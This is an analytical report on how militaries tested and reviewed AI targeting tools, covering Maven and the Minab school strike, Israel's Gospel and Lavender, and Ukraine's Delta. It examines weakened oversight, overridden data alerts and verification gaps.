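General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, did much to turn Maven from an analyst's aid into a targeting tool. He oversaw live-fire exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020. In the first, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, the software found a tank in satellite images, a person approved it as a target, and the software signalled a rocket launcher to fire. The process took 743 minutes, but by 2024 the corps had reportedly cut it to under a minute.

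Maven also changed the staff's work. American officers divide an attack into six steps: identifying a target, locating it, filtering out anything that is not a lawful target, ranking the rest, assigning each to a unit, and firing. By 2024 Maven could perform four of the six. A cell of about 20 people could reportedly match the output of the roughly 2,000 who did this work during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it.

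Much of that saving may have come from no longer copying data between programs, a step that causes errors as well as delay. But neither comparison separates clerical time from time spent examining the target. A staff of 20 also includes far fewer people who might know that a building's use has changed.

Scarlet Dragon resembled an operational test in that soldiers used the software with live weapons and developers revised it in response. The developers made 62 changes in ten months while the corps was deployed in Europe. However, the corps was judging a tool that its own commander had championed, and the public results cover speed and output, not how often the software flagged the wrong object. Maven appeared in 141 exercises and experiments between 2023 and 2025, so the military had many chances to count such errors.

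In April 2022 Kurilla took over Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and made Maven part of the command's work. As Rosen's theory would predict, the tool spread when an officer who believed in it was promoted. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth was more doubtful at first. He became head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, as it was preparing to take over the project, and he suspected Maven of being careless about the principles of targeting. He later called it "important work". It isn't public whether test results changed his mind, or whether his agency changed the software first.

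### Combat use and the accuracy figures

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American personnel used satellite intelligence and Maven to find Russian equipment, then passed the locations to Ukrainian forces. Because the two armies divided the work of targeting, an American review could cover how well the software found vehicles, but not how a Ukrainian officer checked a location before firing.

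Central Command moved Maven quickly from exercises to combat after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. In February 2024 its staff used the software to narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and to locate rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. The command had about 13,000 Maven accounts that year, but only about 2,500 people logged in at least a few times a week. The rest had less opportunity to learn where the software tends to fail.

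The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times was still citing these figures in 2026, in an article in which a Ukrainian drone developer said automatic targeting worked on fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. Developers have since changed Maven's models many times, so the Pentagon's figures are out of date and do not indicate its accuracy over Iran.

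The figures were also hard to interpret when they were new, because a single percentage does not separate missed objects from false alarms. They describe a vision model's analysis of images, so they do not apply to a target that enters Maven from an intelligence database without any vision model having examined it.

Tom's Hardware cites another figure, a 25 per cent rate of "error propagation" in AI-assisted targeting, from research by CSIS. It does not identify the system or the test, so the number can't be applied to Maven.

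The Pentagon began adding Claude to Maven in late 2024. The Claude models of the time received a security accreditation called Impact Level 6, which allows software to handle secret data. This is one of the few formal reviews in Maven's history with a public result. On the quality of the answers, Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 test in which leading language models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models had to answer from memory. Maven's users can give a model intelligence reports to work from, and newer models are better, so the error rate in Maven could be much lower. Finding out would require a test in Maven itself, with real reports.

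Computer vision had raised the number of targets that Maven's users could process from under 100 a day to about 1,000, and language models reportedly raised it to 5,000. At that rate, 20 people working around the clock would each have to handle about ten targets an hour.

### NATO's purchase and the order of March 2026

NATO's communications agency and Palantir completed the sale of a NATO version of Maven to Allied Command Operations on 25 March 2025. NATO planned to start using the software within 30 days, and staff used it in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence that May. By August the Joint Warfare Centre, which trains NATO headquarters, had reported that the system was in place across the command and that the centre's own staff were learning to use it. In October it was the main platform for another large exercise, Steadfast Duel.

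The American corps spent years using Maven in exercises before Central Command relied on it in combat. NATO bought the system before practising with it, though this was less risky because the alliance could draw on American experience and was not fighting a war. But American results come from American data, staff and rules of engagement, and NATO does not appear to have published its own certification result for Maven.

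In the United States, the Pentagon's leaders were now pushing for AI adoption. Biden administration appointees at the CDAO had reportedly held back some AI development over safety and reliability concerns, but that stopped in 2025. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract for Maven from $480 million to $1.3 billion. By then Maven had more than 20,000 active users.

On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed the order to make Maven standard equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that it called for Maven to become a programme of record by 30 September, meaning an established programme with its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget. The army was to manage all Maven contracts, and oversight was to move from the NGA to the CDAO within 30 days. The NGA had already made its part of Project Maven a programme of record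 in November 2023, so the 2026 order mainly concerned the platform that commanders use. Also in March, the army's Combined Arms Command announced that it would build Maven into its training. Officers who learn to plan with Maven from the start may find it harder to work without it.

The published reasons for making Maven a programme of record were stable funding and continued development. The change could also strengthen the reviews, because a programme of record normally has written requirements and a test plan. But the order also moved Maven into an office that answers to the chairman of the Barrier Removal Board, less than a year after Hegseth halved DOT&E's staff. By March, refusing to approve Maven would have meant taking it away from commanders in the middle of a war.

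The Pentagon's AI chief said that by September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). A single shared system reduces confusion from mismatched files, but it also leaves an officer with fewer separate records to compare when something looks wrong.

Before leaving the NGA in November 2025, Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, and that no human would take part in preparing or distributing it. It is unclear whether this began on schedule. If it did, the commander's own staff would be the first people to check such a report.

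### The opening of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, which is roughly a third of the number of targets generated on the first day.

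Senior officials said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped to choose the weapons, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Preparing a list of proposed targets includes judging whether each one serves the operation's aims. Preparing such a list could take staff hours in earlier conflicts, but much of the work took minutes with Maven, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

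Most fixed sites on an opening list can be chosen before a war starts, so a thousand targets in a day did not require officers to select one every 86 seconds. The time to check them depended on how long the staff had before the president's order, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the order's urgency shortened that time.

Accounts also differ on which language model forces used. The Washington Post reported in March that Claude was part of Maven during the opening strikes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later credited Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, with helping forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Both statements could be true if they describe different tasks or days, but Bloomberg's report that Claude was the only AI system in the classified cloud in early March makes that harder to believe. The difference matters because the public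 account of the Pentagon's tests covers only Claude.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who by then headed Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). He said the tools helped people sift data quickly and that humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when. He did not say how long a person spent on each target or what that person consulted besides Maven.

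### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 people killed, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

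The Pentagon opened an investigation but had not published its findings by mid-October 2026. Most of what outsiders know of it comes from anonymous officials who spoke to the New York Times, CNN and Bloomberg. The accounts agree on the basic error: the school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and American records still listed the site as military.

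President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he did not know enough. By 11 March a preliminary American inquiry had found that US forces were responsible. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, citing the New York Times, reports that officers at Central Command had apparently generated the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The inquiry was also examining the role of the NGA, whose satellite images are supposed to confirm targets.

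The school was not hidden. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and markings for children's games. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that anyone could have read about the school online.

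American analysts had noticed the changes too, and in 2019 they recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, another summary of Bloomberg's investigation. The site's classification stayed the same for the next seven years. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school. An image from 2019 should have shown the pitch that was there in 2018, so the officials may have used an older or less detailed picture.

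In July, CNN cited three people familiar with the decisions who said that commanders, wanting to move quickly, had set aside alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that told users to re-verify old records. "It was obviously old info," one of them said, as quoted in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening sites first, and had not reached many of the fixed sites before the strikes began.

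That order of work was reasonable because missile launchers move and naval bases usually do not. But it meant that commanders knew, or could have known, which records nobody had checked. They could have left those sites off the first day's list, since a naval compound would still have been there a week later. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, made a related point to Bloomberg, distinguishing between rushing to hit planned targets in a war of choice and responding to an attack without time to plan.

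A review by the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists could also have caught the error. These specialists map where civilians live, work and study, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. None of them reviewed the Minab site. Their review was not compulsory, and few specialists were left to do it. Hegseth had cut their teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled some posts.

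### What part the software played

The software seems to have ranked a false record of the school rather than created it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the record already contained the error when the software used it. According to Bloomberg's sources, the site was entered into Maven with the wrong classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day. No public evidence shows that AI chose the school on its own or that a vision model mistook it for a barracks.

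Within about two weeks of the strike, sources were telling journalists that people were to blame, as Semafor reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Semafor added that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. This resembles the lorry case, in which three people checked the same record and none had an independent source.

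Some officers at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, according to officials involved in the investigation. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who knew its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users' understanding of what such tools do often differs from the contract.

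If this account is right, automation bias only partly describes what happened. The officers relied on a check that nobody had promised to make, much as the fighter pilots over northern Iraq relied on the AWACS crew, but they did not accept a wrong output despite contrary evidence in front of them. Better training on what Maven does not do, or a prominent date next to every target, might have helped.

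The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, puts more of the responsibility on how the military set up the software. Its *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can flag the age of data and request newer images, so if the military fed Maven outdated data, the failure to use these functions was preventable. The argument depends on what Central Command's version could do in February, which is not public. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg it had already found some anomalies.

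The new function is useful, but it still carries the risk that officers will trust Maven too much. Those who wrongly believed that Maven checked its data now have better reason to believe it, and may check less carefully themselves. How far they can rely on it depends on how many bad records it misses, which cannot be judged from the few anomalies it has found. Testers could estimate the miss rate by planting outdated records among good ones and counting how many the software catches.

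The CNN and Bloomberg accounts also leave unclear where the warnings appeared and who saw them. CNN's sources said that warnings existed and commanders overrode them, while Bloomberg's said that some staff expected warnings from Maven. Perhaps the alerts were in the older databases and did not carry over to the Maven screen, or senior officers saw them and junior staff did not. If the alerts never reached the screen, engineers can fix that, but commanders who read a warning and dismiss it will probably also dismiss a better one.

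Nobody has said publicly whether the school's own record carried an alert, how many people looked at it, or whether Claude summarised or ranked it. It is also unknown how many of the other targets on the first day rested on equally old records. Nobody would notice an outdated record if the site was still a base, because the record would do no harm.

The same mistake could have happened without AI, since the false classification was in the database before Maven used it. Maven may have made the mistake more likely by helping a small staff prepare a very long target list quickly. A slower process would not necessarily have caught the error, but it would have forced commanders to attack fewer sites on the first day or start planning earlier.

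A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. A White House spokeswoman rejected the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The law of war requires attackers to verify a target as far as is feasible, whatever software they use, so the legal question depends on what commanders could have checked in the time they had.

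### The hearing of September 2026

More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth on 12 March whether officers had used Maven to identify the school and whether a person had verified the target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while its investigation continued. Hegseth had told *60 Minutes* that the United States never targets civilians, and Central Command would not comment on the role of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

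Six months later, on 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress held a hearing on the wider issue. The commission is a House body chaired by one Democrat and one Republican, and it does not write defence bills. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none from the Pentagon. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

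The military has answered this criticism as Cooper did in March, by saying that people make every final decision about what to attack. On the available evidence that is true, including at Minab, where commanders approved the list that included the school. The witnesses did not really contradict the admiral, but they disagreed with him about whether an approval is worth much when the person giving it has little time and only one record to look at.

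Knowing how long an officer spends on each nomination, and what share of nominations officers refuse, would help to settle this. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the nominations are excellent or that nobody examines them properly. The Pentagon could find out which by having a separate team check a random sample of approved targets against new images. It could do this during or after a campaign, and the results need not reveal any target's location.

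Within a week of the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials about possibly faulty AI-assisted operations, according to Briseño (2026) in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff they intended to hold the Minab report until after the November elections at the earliest, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the inquiry had been almost complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way.

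The House defence bill would require the department to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, so the department would control when the 30 days begin. The Senate's draft is also meant to compel the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations.

### Outcomes at each stage

The public record supports a firm judgement on only a few of the reviews that Maven might have faced.

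| Stage | Review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2017 | Independent operational test | Unknown, but perhaps never applied, because the contract treated Maven as permanent research |
| Exercises, from 2020 | Trials with real users | Weakened, because the unit that championed the tool also judged it |
| Strikes of 2024 | Measurement of accuracy | Carried out, but it is unknown whether a low score could have stopped use |
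| Addition of Claude, 2024 | Security authorisation | Retained |
| NATO purchase, 2025 | NATO or national certification | Unknown |
| Programme of record, 2026 | Operational test overseen by DOT&E | Unknown for Maven, though the office itself has been weakened |
| First strikes on Iran, 2026 | Renewed verification of old target records | Bypassed, if CNN's sources are right and the alerts were binding |
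| First strikes on Iran, 2026 | Review by civilian-harm specialists | Never applied to the school, after cuts had weakened the teams |

The security authorisation is the clearest case of a review that was kept. Reviews of whether Maven gives good answers are much harder to trace. No legal weapons review of Maven is public. Lawyers may have decided that it was not a weapon, reviewed it in secret, or never been asked to review it.

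The pressure of the war explains only the decision to set aside the alerts, if CNN's account is correct. The civilian-harm review was missing because of staff cuts that Hegseth made before the campaign, and the false record dates from years of peace.

Some of the secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew that Maven's accuracy fell sharply in fog would move launchers in fog. But Military Times reported in August that DOT&E's annual reports are no longer public, so outsiders cannot check them for a test of Maven. The Minab report could show whether officers had to act on the alerts, and so whether they broke a rule or used discretion the rules allowed.

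## Reports from the wars in Gaza and Ukraine

American forces practised with Maven for years before relying on it in a large war, while Israel and Ukraine expanded their use of decision-support tools after being attacked. Israeli soldiers have told journalists a good deal about how they used the tools in Gaza, but the Israeli military disputes much of it. Most public information about Ukraine's tools comes from the officials and developers who promote them.

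### What the Gospel and Lavender do

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) created a targeting directorate after running short of targets in earlier wars. The directorate's hundreds of soldiers and analysts build a "bank" of targets before a conflict starts, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends physical objects as targets. The Washington Post describes it as a set of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels and rockets. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging. A former officer told the newspaper that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Another program, Fire Factory, helps plan air strikes and was first used in combat in 2021, according to Sylvia (2025).

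Lavender assigns scores to people. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that it, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". Developers give the algorithm data on people they already believe to be militants, and on a much larger population that nobody has labelled either way. The algorithm learns what people in the first group have in common and scores everyone else by their resemblance to them. Being in a chat group with a militant or changing phones often can raise a person's score. Officers reportedly choose the score above which they can mark someone as a target for attack.

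This method learns without examples of confirmed civilians. A militant's cousin or a police officer may call many of the same people as a militant, and so receive a high score. The Gospel reportedly had a similar weakness in 2021. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank that the Israeli military had briefed, found that the system had data on targets but none on the objects that analysts had examined and rejected.

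The IDF describes both tools more modestly. In an account last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In its reply to the Guardian, it also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

That denial is hard to reconcile with a presentation that the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave eight months before the war. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. The IDF's statement could still be narrowly true of Lavender if another program produces the scores and Lavender only stores them. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the New York Times that Lavender was a database of suspects' phone numbers and addresses,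 which is closer to the IDF's description than to the Post's.

### Approval steps before October 2023

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated the target before it entered the target bank, five people told the Post.

Before targeting a man at home, an officer had to establish that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find out where he lived and know when he was there, according to *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine. This was feasible because the list of such targets contained only a few dozen people.

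Commanders also accepted less risk to civilians. In the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) reports that officers often approved strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk up to five civilian lives and, rarely, ten or more, though the actual death toll was sometimes much higher.

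Criticism of AI tools within the Israeli military had weakened before the war. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, had written a book about overcoming the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Under him and other intelligence leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders whom colleagues considered resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier.

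An internal audit had found that some language software misinterpreted Arabic slang. Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two meanings. Reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so a commander who knew about the audit could not tell which findings to doubt. Former officers also said that junior analysts had lost their customary freedom to bypass their superiors when raising a warning. Some of these officers had opposed Sariel's changes and blamed them for the failure to foresee the Hamas attack, so they may have described the old unit too favourably.

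### What changed after the attack

Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and abducted about 250. At 1 p.m. that day, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike a wide range of targets and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises the New York Times investigation that revealed the order. The Times reporters reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew their content.

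The order made every Hamas fighter a potential target, whatever his rank. The air force used up much of the prewar target bank within days. Five officers told Kingsley that many colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day. The demand for new targets gave the military a strong reason to rely on software.

| Subject | Soldiers' accounts | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
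| Evidence needed to target a person | +972: officers had to treat Lavender's choice as an order from about two weeks into the war. Kingsley: in some units, a listing in Lavender was enough | An analyst must examine each target independently, and superiors would have overruled anyone who relied only on Lavender |
| Sources needed | The Post: the military cut two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one, and some soldiers used none | Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target |
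| Time for the check | +972: about 20 seconds for a junior suspect. The Post: from three minutes to five hours | It gives no time, but requires a thorough examination and a second officer's approval |
| Error rate | +972: about 10 per cent in a sample of several hundred | It gives no rate, but says the tools reduce errors |
| Civilians at risk | +972: up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant. Kingsley: an order allowed up to 20 | It acknowledges that the rules changed, but says commanders assess every strike individually |

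The reported checking times may differ because they describe different units or stages. The officer who spent 20 seconds on a suspect was confirming that the suspect was a man, because the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had no women. An assessment of the likely harm to civilians still followed. But the 20-second check could not detect a civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly marked, and +972's sources said that no other check did.

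The reported accuracy test is unusual because armed forces seldom reveal that they have tested the accuracy of such a tool. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised wide use of the lists. A sample of that size is adequate for estimating a rate, since even with 300 people the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way.

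The result may not have applied to later strikes. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so a person affiliated with it is not necessarily a lawful target. The officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the definition of an operative was also broad enough to include police and civil defence workers. Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 mistakes, but if the army had sampled at a stricter threshold, the true number was probably higher.

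The test also left out errors in finding the person. People in Gaza lost their phones or gave them to relatives, and B. said that this caused most of the mistakes. If a score were right about a man's membership 90 per cent of the time, and the phone record were right about his identity equally often, both would be right in only 81 per cent of cases, assuming the errors were independent.

Sources told +972 that people approved each target but hardly examined it. The IDF rejects a different claim, that its tools select targets autonomously, as "completely false". Its description of its written procedure is relevant to the sources' allegation only if soldiers followed that procedure.

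Kingsley's account suggests that some units bypassed the review procedure. At least eight officers said that verification varied from unit to unit. The stricter units counted someone as a militant only after an Arabic speaker had overheard him discussing his role in Hamas's armed wing. If the procedure always required such an independent check, the laxer units bypassed it. If commanders authorised those units to rely on Lavender, as +972 reports, the army itself weakened the rule. The IDF does not appear to have published the full procedure or how often analysts reject a nomination, and either would help to show which happened.

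### Estimating who was in the building

Officers also used software to estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared current phone use in each with prewar levels. Officers then typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. One soldier told the Post that his unit's program showed a green light if estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb.

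If a building had 40 residents before the war and phone use in its sector has fallen by three-quarters, the model estimates that ten people remain and shows green. But 60 people may be inside if the other families in the street have moved in because the building has a basement. The phone count also misses young children and people whose phone batteries are flat, which was common because Israel had cut Gaza's electricity supply.

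In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found population figures for 620 blocks in the source code of the IDF's public evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census. The organisation could not confirm what they were for, but they closely resemble what the soldiers described.

From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was dangerously inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. According to internal assessments, little changed for at least several weeks. Eleven officers told Kingsley that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed, so the military had almost no way to measure the model's errors.

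The IDF did not answer the newspaper's questions about the model. It says it estimates civilian harm by various methods, using all the information reasonably available. Kingsley confirms that better methods existed, such as tracing the phones of a building's known residents, but this could take over an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said officers often lacked the time or resources for such methods when pursuing low-ranking militants.

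### What later reporting corroborates

+972 relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents, while the Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. Some of the same people may have spoken to more than one newsroom, so the three investigations may not independently confirm one another. Not all the sources were hostile to the software, and B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

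The claim that the IDF loosened its limits on civilian harm has the strongest support, because reporters saw military records and the IDF acknowledged that its rules had changed. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?", which alerts officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often a family home, but it could not confirm other technical details. The Post and the Times found soldiers who described strikes carried out without any corroboration of Lavender's lists. The 20-second check, the 90 per cent result and the total of 37,000 still rest on +972's anonymous sources.

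Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns other parts of the system. In September 2025 Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to some of its cloud services after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on them. This supports the reports of mass surveillance, which supplied the tools with data. In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz obtained internal documents about drone software that the military used extensively over Gaza to classify targets in real time. Neither disclosure shows how long analysts spent on each name. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

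Not all the deaths can be attributed to software. In 2014, Israeli officers telephoned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, and dropped a small warning projectile before bombing his home, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023, they gave no warning before bombing the house he was visiting. His brother said the attack killed al-Najjar and 20 relatives. By then the military had made the warnings optional, but it had not yet given the approval for Lavender that +972 describes.

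### How Delta grew from a volunteer project

Delta, Ukraine's best-known decision-support tool, began outside the government. In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in the east, a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka started flying drones for the Ukrainian army. Its members, many of them from the software industry, later developed Delta, a shared digital map that troops can open on an ordinary laptop or tablet. It combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from people in occupied areas. Other volunteers built Kropyva, a tablet program that helps artillery crews calculate where to aim.

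The developers later worked in a Ministry of Defence centre for new technology. Units were already using Delta widely against the full-scale invasion when the cabinet formally authorised it for the armed forces in February 2023. The same decision allowed the ministry to keep Delta's cloud servers abroad, where Russian missiles could not reach them. In August 2025 the ministry announced that it had introduced the system at every level of the defence forces.

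Security received the most visible attention because anyone who broke into Delta could see where Ukrainian units were. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned that attackers had sent Delta users false certificate updates from a hijacked ministry email account. The updates contained malware that stole files. American reviewers would have examined this kind of risk before granting a system authority to operate, but even a well-protected program is vulnerable if attackers can trick its users.

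At a NATO exercise in 2024, engineers connected Delta to Topaz, a Polish system for directing artillery. A successful connection shows that a target's coordinates arrive intact, but not that the target was identified correctly.

The ministry also developed Avengers, software that searches drone and camera video for military vehicles. In 2024 the ministry claimed that Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That figure does not account for false alarms or missed vehicles, and the ministry does not appear to have published a rate for either. Because the ministry develops, uses and approves the tool, poor results could go unreported outside it.

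Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must carry out legal weapons reviews. Israel has not joined the protocol. The effect of this difference is hard to see from outside, because neither country has published a legal weapons review of its targeting software. Ukraine's plans for regulating civilian AI exclude defence.

### Brave1 and faster authorisation

By 2023 Ukraine had hundreds of small developers, and military units found their products through friends and donors. In April that year the government launched Brave1, an organisation that gives developers grants and puts them in touch with test ranges and military units. Its experts assess whether a proposal would be useful at the front. This filters out some proposals, but Brave1 exists to get more technology to the troops, so it is not an independent reviewer as DOT&E is meant to be.

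The Ministry of Defence normally has to approve a product separately before the state buys it in quantity. Steckler found that this approval can now take as little as two weeks for uncrewed systems. That is long enough to fly a drone, jam it and check that its warhead is safe to handle, but a two-week review in July could not test how a vision model performs in snow.

Units also shape the market directly. Since 2024, drone crews have earned points for hits they record on video, once officials verify the footage. They can exchange the points for equipment through Brave1's online marketplace, so a product that fails at the front will lose customers quickly, even without a written test report.

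### Combat as a test

Ukrainian developers often do most of their testing at the front, which exposes some faults better than any laboratory could. Russian jammers change frequency within weeks, and Russian troops set out inflatable and wooden decoys. If Delta directs a crew to a plywood launcher, the crew loses a drone, but the drone's camera may show the mistake seconds before or after the hit. The developers can then add the pictures to their training data and may correct the fault within days.

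This works when an error is visible, harms the people who use the tool and is reported to someone who can correct it. A strike on a civilian may meet none of those conditions. The crew sees an explosion where it expected one, and the people who know who was in the house are on the other side of the front line. The points scheme rewards crews for uploading their successes but not for reporting that they hit the wrong target.

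Rare errors are also hard to detect in combat. If a unit acts on 300 nominations and finds no serious mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. Statisticians estimate this 95 per cent upper confidence limit by dividing three by the number of trials. At 12,000 detections a week, 1 per cent would be 120 errors. The calculation assumes that somebody checked all 300 cases, which troops under fire seldom have time to do.

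Even less evidence remains when the software misses a vehicle. A crew may discover the vehicle when it opens fire, but may not know that a camera had filmed it an hour earlier.

Feedback was even weaker in Gaza. Israeli officers received quick confirmation that a bomb had hit the intended building, but they rarely learned who had died there. B. told +972 that analysts checked Lavender's results at first and later confirmed only that the target was a man, because the system seemed to be right most of the time. "It has proven itself," he said. This resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, since each strike without a known error made the skipped check seem less necessary. But the military was hardly looking for errors, so the lack of known errors was little evidence that Lavender was accurate.

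Checking a random sample of the targets these tools nominate would help reveal errors, especially if the sample included targets that analysts rejected. Israel reportedly did part of this once, before approving Lavender's wider use. Repeating the check each time officers changed the threshold would have shown them how the change affected errors. Ukraine could run the same checks on Delta's stored video without delaying any strike, and the Pentagon could run them on Maven.

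### Culture, doctrine and pressure compared

Israel built its targeting software in an elite intelligence unit, with support from the chief of staff. Volunteers outside the army's control developed Ukraine's software, and politicians and officials adopted it once it had proved useful. The theories of innovation suggest that reviews would be stronger in Israel, since the state ran the programme from the start and had years of relative peace to test it. Israel did have more checks on individual targets, but the officers who championed the technology also reorganised the unit whose analysts were best placed to criticise it.

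After the attack, the mood in the Israeli military affected how officers applied the remaining rules. Five senior officers independently described that mood to Kingsley with the same slang phrase for attacking an enemy without restraint. Some commanders still tried hard to maintain standards. The Ukrainian military's culture is harder to judge because there has been no investigation of Delta comparable to those of Lavender. Ukrainian soldiers have complained publicly about bureaucracy and bad equipment, but they may be reluctant to expose their country's mistakes while defending it. The lack of comparable reports is therefore not evidence that Ukraine checks its targets more carefully.

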